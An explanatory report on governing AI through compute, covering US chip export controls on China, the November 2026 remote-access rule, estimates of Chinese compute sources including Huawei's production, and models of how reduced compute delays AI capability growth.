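# Controlling AI Compute and Its Effects on AI Models and Applications

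## Why governments try to control AI through computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A government can regulate AI through compute by deciding who may buy the chips, how much electricity a data centre may draw, or which very large computations a company must report. Since October 2022, for example, United States export rules have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Governments adopt such rules because they expect AI models and their uses to change as a result, even though the rules do not specify what a model may do or what people may use it for.

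Rivalry between states is the most visible motive. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an estimate that selling three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. For governments with this motive, the controls work if Chinese developers have fewer chips and progress more slowly. Safety is another motive, and some people concerned about it also favour chip controls. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI work only by the length of their lead over China, and so should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and doubts that anyone knows how large a lead would be enough.

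### From chip to product

The AI industry has three layers, and OpenAI's model GPT-4, released in 2023, involved all three. The American company Nvidia designed the A100 chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced it. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI rented the chips from Microsoft. A Microsoft site in Iowa of the type that trained GPT-4 probably has a power capacity of more than 100 megawatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

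The infrastructure layer consists of chips, data centres, electricity and cloud services (computers rented over the internet). GPT-4 and OpenAI, the company that trained it, belong to the model layer. The application layer includes the products that people build on a model, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, and what users do with them. OpenAI still owns very little of the hardware it uses, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its rented capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its products reach around one billion people.

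An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the parameters as they go. Training compute is the number of operations this takes. Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and inference compute is the number of operations that takes. Both are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Large training runs use so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. According to Transformer, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is equivalent to training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, or keeping an ordinary laptop busy for 30 million years.

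One copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular product runs many copies at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The same chips can do all of this work, so a developer that loses a tenth of them can choose whether to train a smaller model, run fewer experiments, or make its users wait.

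### Why compute, and not the models themselves

Governments could regulate AI as they regulate most goods, by acting on the finished product. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on how models are used but doubt that these are enough to address the worst risks. A copy of a model runs on so few chips that nobody can reliably find every copy. Developers publish the parameters of some models, and thieves might steal those of others. Even a single deployment could cause a disaster if the model helped someone design a pathogen, because the pathogen would spread on its own.

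Attention therefore turns to a model's inputs, which are compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement to grade these inputs, and the trained model itself, on four properties that make something easier to govern.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
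| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Made by few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The low ratings for algorithms fit past experience. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A published method is very easy to copy, whereas a chip running one user's computation cannot run another's at the same time.

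Large data centres are hard to hide. In *Huawei Horinger*, the research group Epoch AI uses satellite images to date each stage of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It judged that one building was in operation by 12 May 2026 because the structure was complete, the images showed colour smears from moving cooling fans, and cars were parked out front. However, Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that it tracks only 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. Satellite images also don't show what computation is running inside a building, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer methods let developers spread one training run over several clusters, which makes it harder to spot.

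Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse others the use of it, if necessary by unplugging it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites as a precedent Amazon's cloud business cutting off the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But an owner can refuse only the customers it can identify. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese users get around its existing rules unless sellers and cloud companies are required to check who their customers are.

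Officials can count chips, and each chip has a known speed. Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same number of operations per second. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total as of January 2026. Officials can use such counts to work out the most training a site could do in a given time. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site can perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, so it would need about a week at full speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A real training run would take longer, since chips seldom work at full speed and much training uses more precise arithmetic, which is slower.

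A government can accurately measure the computing power used to train a model and still misjudge what the model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese-language news article *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

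A few companies dominate parts of the AI chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and in early 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre chip design at over 90%. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect almost every buyer in the world. But controls also give buyers a reason to find other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% in the coming years, partly because of US restrictions and partly because Beijing is pushing Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

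### The levers

Governments have used or considered the following instruments.

- Export controls forbid the sale of chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it.
- Limits on data-centre capacity cap the hardware or electricity that a site, company or country may use.
- Compute thresholds attach legal duties to a model, or to its developer, once training passes a set number of FLOP.
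- Duties on cloud providers oblige companies that rent out chips to check their customers, report very large jobs or cut off offenders.
- Mechanisms built into chips restrict what the hardware can do after its sale, for instance through a licence that expires.
- Taxes make compute dearer without forbidding any use of it.
- Quotas fix how much compute may go to a given purpose.
- Subsidies give compute to people who could not otherwise afford it, such as university researchers.

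Some of these levers exist in law, and others have only been proposed. Thresholds are the clearest example of a lever that need not take any compute away. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to pick out models for closer study, and choosing safety measures only after that study. Cloud providers can already do part of what governments might ask of them, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that the traces by which a provider recognises AI training change as methods change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing chips that enforce a ceiling on FLOP and a worldwide registry of who owns them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current policy instruments tend to assume, without a demonstration, that engineers could build such things securely. To illustrate quotas, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*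 (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a company that reduces the share of its compute used for research into stronger capabilities from 66% to 20%, while most of the rest goes to customers.

### Spillover, and five things that can change

A spillover is a change that a rule at the infrastructure layer causes at the model or application layer, whether or not the government intended it. For example, an export rule might weaken a Chinese developer's next model, which is the rule's purpose, but also lead the developer to write more efficient software, which the government presumably did not want.

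Limits on computing power can change AI in several ways, which do not always occur together. They can affect what a model is able to do, such as the problems it can solve and the length of task it can finish, or when a given capability arrives. A developer with half the chips may build the same model as before but release it months later. A government that wants time to prepare would count that as a success, but one that wants its rival never to have the model would not.

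Price and availability matter more to users than to developers. AI companies commonly charge by the amount of text a model processes, which roughly tracks the inference compute they use. Scarce chips can therefore mean higher prices or tighter limits on use even when the model stays the same. Openness of release is whether a developer keeps a model on its own servers or publishes its parameters as an open-weight model, which others can run and alter on their own machines. After publication, the developer's supply of chips no longer determines who can use the model.

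The amount of compute used to train a model, counted in FLOP, is a poor guide to its conduct, meaning what it tends to do and which requests it refuses. Two equally capable models can respond quite differently to a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers shape much of a model's conduct after the main stage of training, through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Its compute therefore goes into both capability and conduct. Sastry and colleagues also note that small amounts of further training can make a model less safe.

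### The argument for control, as a chain

The case for compute controls usually comes in one sentence: fewer chips, less dangerous AI. Spelled out, it has five premises.

1. The rule reduces the compute that its target can use.
2. Less compute means weaker or later models.
3. Nothing substitutes for the lost compute.
4. The change in models alters applications in the intended direction.
5. The gain exceeds the side effects.

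The important word in the first premise is "use". A developer that cannot buy foreign chips might rent them in another country, buy them from smugglers or switch to domestic ones, so the number of chips a country imports does not determine how much computing power its developers can use.

The second premise draws on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance on its training task improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Performance on particular tasks follows this pattern less closely. Some papers state the premise openly as an assumption. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* begins its case for overseeing large clusters by assuming that a model's performance results directly from its training compute. The paper adds that compute also affects a model's impact by limiting how many copies the developer can run.

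A simple product shows what the third premise excludes. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a rule halves a developer's training compute while better algorithms double its efficiency, effective compute stays the same. Limiting compute therefore holds a developer back only if it cannot make that gain despite the rule, or if unrestricted rivals make it too and stay ahead. Developers can also make up for lost training compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats the second approach as a way to reach frontier capabilities with no extra training compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about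 six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely through distillation and the reuse of proven methods.

The fourth premise links models to their uses. Weaker general models do not necessarily mean fewer harmful uses, because some specialised systems, including military ones, need little compute. The link also depends on the government's aim. The same chip rule may help slow a rival's army but do nothing to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

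The fifth premise is a comparison between things that are hard to weigh against each other. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance in general, list among its risks the loss of personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, the concentration of power in whoever controls the chips, and an incentive for the target to build its own supply chain.

Governments can also set conditions on the use of compute without reducing its supply. These rules can affect AI applications directly, without first making models weaker. For example, a cloud provider might cut off a customer who is running a fraud. Such a rule depends on whether the provider can identify these customers and whether they can get compute elsewhere.

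## How far chip controls reduce the compute available to Chinese developers

Chinese developers get compute from four sources: foreign chips they buy legally, Chinese-made chips, chips they rent in data centres abroad, and smuggled chips. US rules have affected all four since 2022, but China's total compute has kept growing. The controls may still have reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, if the total would have grown much faster without them.

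### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. Its first rule on advanced AI chips dates from 7 October 2022 and also covers some supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Fast connections matter because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, which it could sell in China without a licence. The H800 did as much arithmetic per second as the H100.

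BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the test of connection speed with one of performance density, or computing power relative to chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the new rules also stopped Chinese companies from ordering high-end chips through their overseas affiliates. But buyers kept the chips they already had. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on chips of the H100's generation that Nvidia had been allowed to export, according to the Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

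Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, and this time the replacement chip had less computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the later H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The US government halted H20 sales in 2025 and allowed them again that July, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that month, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Chinese firms have since found other products just below the limits. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which most people use for gaming and design, to run AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

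In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a far broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen allied countries could buy freely, many others could buy up to a national cap, and BIS would normally refuse licences for the most sensitive destinations. Small buyers could take up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power) a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. The government formally repealed it in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard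 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Its caps therefore did not contribute to the shortage in China.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on exporting the H200 and similar chips to China. It previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but now considers each application on its merits, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own users, according to the text in the Federal Register. The US government also takes a quarter of the sales revenue.

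This loosening did little to increase Chinese supply because Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect its own chip industry. The Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports and that many of the chips are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. Some of the 2026 shortage is therefore China's own choice. US rules still limited that choice, since the best Nvidia chips were not on offer, but an estimate that attributes the whole shortage to the rules will overstate their effect.

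### The remote-access rule of November 2026

As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

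The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if the sender knows they are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

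Several provisions stop companies from splitting or disguising a large rental. BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies receive, including through an intermediary, across data centres that share resources and workloads. An operator that bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company also needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. According to the National Law Review (2026), the exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

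Data centres that were already renting out this much compute to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products a user sees.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent to these countries will reach prohibited users. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Another part makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories produce the advanced chips they design. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of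 AI Lead*, which cites the Financial Times.

### What 12 million TPP buys

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) calculates how many of each product it takes to exceed the limit.

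| Nvidia product | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. 12 million TPP corresponds to about 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, whichever chips a data centre uses.

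How much training this allows depends on how well the developer uses the chips. Suppose that a developer rents 758 H100s for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and the run achieves 40% of that on average. The total is

758 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Running 758 chips for a full year at the same rate gives just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than ten years on those chips, or 90 days on about 32,000 H100s. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train.

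The 40% is an assumption, and a developer might do better or worse. In its estimate of China's demand for compute, ChinaTalk assumed 80% for chips in training and 20% averaged over a whole fleet. At 80%, the 90-day total rises to about 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and at 20% it falls to about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double these totals, because a chip performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. The highest combination, 80% with 8-bit numbers, gives about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

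A company below the limit can still fine-tune existing models, run small experiments and offer a modest product. If one copy of a large model needs three dozen chips, 758 H100s can run about twenty copies, which is too few for a popular product. The new limit is less than half of what the earlier US Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

Recent Chinese models used far more compute. Researchers at the nonprofit Unemployment Labs concluded that four Chinese companies had used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, to train six models released since April 2026. They studied the published parameters of Chinese open-weight models. A model's parameters begin as random numbers, and how the chips generate them depends on the number of processor cores in each chip. Traces of these starting values survive training, so the researchers recovered them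 and looked for the hardware that would reproduce them.

The researchers tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time. They estimate that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, according to the Financial Express. The method identifies the type of chip but not its location, so it cannot show whether the developers rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones. Either way, the sales ban had not kept these chips from Chinese developers.

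### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these, since the chip stays where it is. BIS once advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority to impose every part of the new rule.

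The rule tries to avoid the difficulty by regulating the hardware. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will use them in a forbidden way, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. In May 2026, before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote that BIS could restrict remote access by attaching conditions to chip export licences, a power it had not used. On this view, the rule is strongest for sales of new chips.

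The legal basis looks weaker for chips that are already installed. An operator in Malaysia may have bought its chips lawfully and may only want to keep serving an existing customer, which involves moving no hardware. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country. But existing providers have made no such change, and WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition their 90-day licences would lift.

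BIS also argues that some rentals were illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now reads this as covering a data centre in another country if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of its compute, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review article is sarcastic about this reading, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute and companies had built a regional industry on the belief that renting was allowed. If a court rejected the reading, BIS would lose its claim that those past rentals were illegal, but the 2026 rule would still govern new sales.

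The rule has an undisputed gap inside the United States. A chip that an American company installs in Virginia has not left the country, so BIS has no export to control, and the rule as written does not cover a Chinese company that rents the chip. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have had reasons to leave remote access open, since it lets the government observe Chinese technology companies, preserves business for American cloud providers, and gives the United States something to withdraw later. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the treatment of data centres inside the country.

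### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Estimates of China's total AI compute differ by almost a factor of two. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented chips, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Someone else at ChinaTalk then estimated how much compute Chinese AI work would require and also got 2.8 million, but said this method involved much more guesswork.

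The Institute for Progress puts the 2026 total at 4.6 million and, before the November rule, expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute also counts rented and smuggled chips. The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If the forecast counts operations on 16-bit numbers, this is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. All of these figures show rapid growth or are compatible with it, so the controls have at most slowed the growth of Chinese compute.

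The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents nearly a quarter of its compute supply through remote access and gets another fifth from smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times. Out of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, those shares come to about 1 million rented and 0.9 million smuggled, leaving 2.7 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips together. The institute expected rented compute to rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and about 65% of China's compute to come from American-designed chips.

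ChinaTalk agrees that remote access provides about a fifth of Chinese compute as of November 2026. The share is larger for the most advanced work because rented chips tend to sit in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute suitable for training the strongest models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It warns that its numbers are illustrative. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk also finds that sites in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

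The smuggled quantity is the hardest to estimate, since researchers have to extrapolate from cases that came to light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute at the time. The Institute for Progress later estimated a smaller share, one fifth, but this does not mean that the smuggled stock has shrunk, because a fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000, which is more than Epoch AI's median.

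Some evidence also suggests that enforcement reduces these flows. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. This drop probably overstates the compute that Chinese developers lost, because they could still rent chips that stayed in Malaysia.

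According to ServerNews' account of the institute's study, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Chip controls cannot explain all of that difference. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably buy fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

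The rules stop purchases that Chinese companies want to make and can pay for. ChinaTalk reports, citing a disclosure by the US House of Representatives, that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad and added about a quarter to the Institute for Progress's total for China.

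### What Huawei can add

China does not yet have a large domestic chip industry, which would make foreign chips less important. Western chips were used to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin come next, followed by several startups with modest sales, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*.

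Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI converts Huawei's output to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The real gap may be wider, since Huawei's software is less mature and its chips probably spend more time idle.

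Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI expects, and still estimated that they would provide only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. In its assessment of the H200 decision, the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to reach only 1–2% of US production that year.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. The US has banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips, 750,000 units, use a slower type of memory, so they are suited mainly to reading the user's text, the first stage of answering a request. Another 430,000 use Samsung memory from Huawei's stockpile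 or memory smuggled in 2025. Only about 240,000, or 16%, have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the last 80,000 use more recently smuggled memory.

Huawei will probably exhaust its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of it is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

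Processors are less of a constraint on quantity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month to make millions of processors, while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. SMIC also has other customers, which may be why the Hindustan Times describes its capacity as limited.

Export controls on chipmaking machines affect the quality of Chinese chips more than their quantity. SMIC cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and the circuits on its best chips are about half as dense as those made with the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei compensates by linking many weaker chips together. One of its systems has 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects memory to become less scarce by 2028 and the weakness of each chip to become the larger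 problem.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the company's largest, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. It expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. This implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as much as ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers rent abroad in total.

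Comparing the biggest sites shows how much compute one company can gather in one place. It is a weaker measure of a country's total, since developers can use many smaller sites. The gap between the biggest sites still matters for the largest training runs, and it explains why Chinese developers went abroad, where the Johor and Batam sites added more than eight times Horinger's capacity in nine months.

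The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, the Hindustan Times reports. That share would also rise if China bought fewer foreign chips, so a high share does not guarantee a large supply. Chinese chips may be getting good enough for the hardest work, though. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal.

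### How much the November rule may take away

The rented chips now at risk amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, so Huawei could not replace them within a year even if it sold every chip to the companies that lost access.

The actual loss depends on how much of the rented supply the rule stops. ChinaTalk measures this loss by how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute. The resulting delay in what Chinese models can do is probably shorter.

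On paper, the rule covers nearly all the rented compute that ChinaTalk could identify. In practice, BIS may approve some licences, interpret the exemption for recommender systems generously, or fail to detect intermediaries. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could plausibly claim the exemption for part of that capacity, so how BIS interprets it could affect a large amount of compute.

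Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis is more confident and told the Wall Street Journal that the regulations "will close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Bankers are now reconsidering loans for a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance.

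Chip controls will not reduce compute equally for all Chinese developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are not profitable and have fewer resources to draw on, according to the Hindustan Times. A cut in China's total compute could therefore stop one developer from training a new model while barely affecting another.

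Chinese companies are also looking for computing capacity in the United States and Europe, although industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year. It has not said which factors will decide whether a data centre may keep serving its Chinese customers.

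## How much less compute slows the growth of AI capability

Chinese developers could lose access to about a million H100-equivalents of rented compute under the November 2026 rule. The setback to their models would depend on how quickly algorithms improve in the meantime.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the product of training compute (C) and algorithmic efficiency (A). If C grows fivefold in a year and A grows sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add, because log 30 = log 5 + log 6. Compute therefore provides log 5 / log 30, or 47%, of the year's progress, and algorithms provide the other 53%. A logarithmic scale also fits how models improve, since each tenfold increase in effective compute tends to bring a similar gain whether the model starts small or large.

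Suppose a developer is 12 months from some milestone, meaning it needs 30 times its present effective compute. If a government freezes C, better algorithms have to supply the whole factor of 30. If A grows sixfold a year, that takes log 30 / log 6 = 1.9 years, or about 23 months. If having less compute for research also cuts the growth of A to threefold a year, it takes log 30 / log 3 = 3.1 years, or about 37 months.

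A one-off cut delays a developer much less than a freeze. If a rule halves C but lets it grow fivefold a year afterwards, the developer falls behind by log 2 / log 30 of a year, about two and a half months, and stays that far behind. A tenfold cut delays it by eight months. Under a freeze the delay keeps growing, and a milestone that was two years away takes nearly four years to reach. A delay in compute delays models by less time. A developer that gets its compute six months late, but whose algorithms improve on schedule, falls only about three months behind in effective compute.

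Researchers know the real growth rates only roughly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold. It cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Training compute may now be growing more slowly. GPT-4 in 2023 was the first model to take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. A tenfold increase over three years would be only about 2.2-fold a year, although this compares models from two companies.

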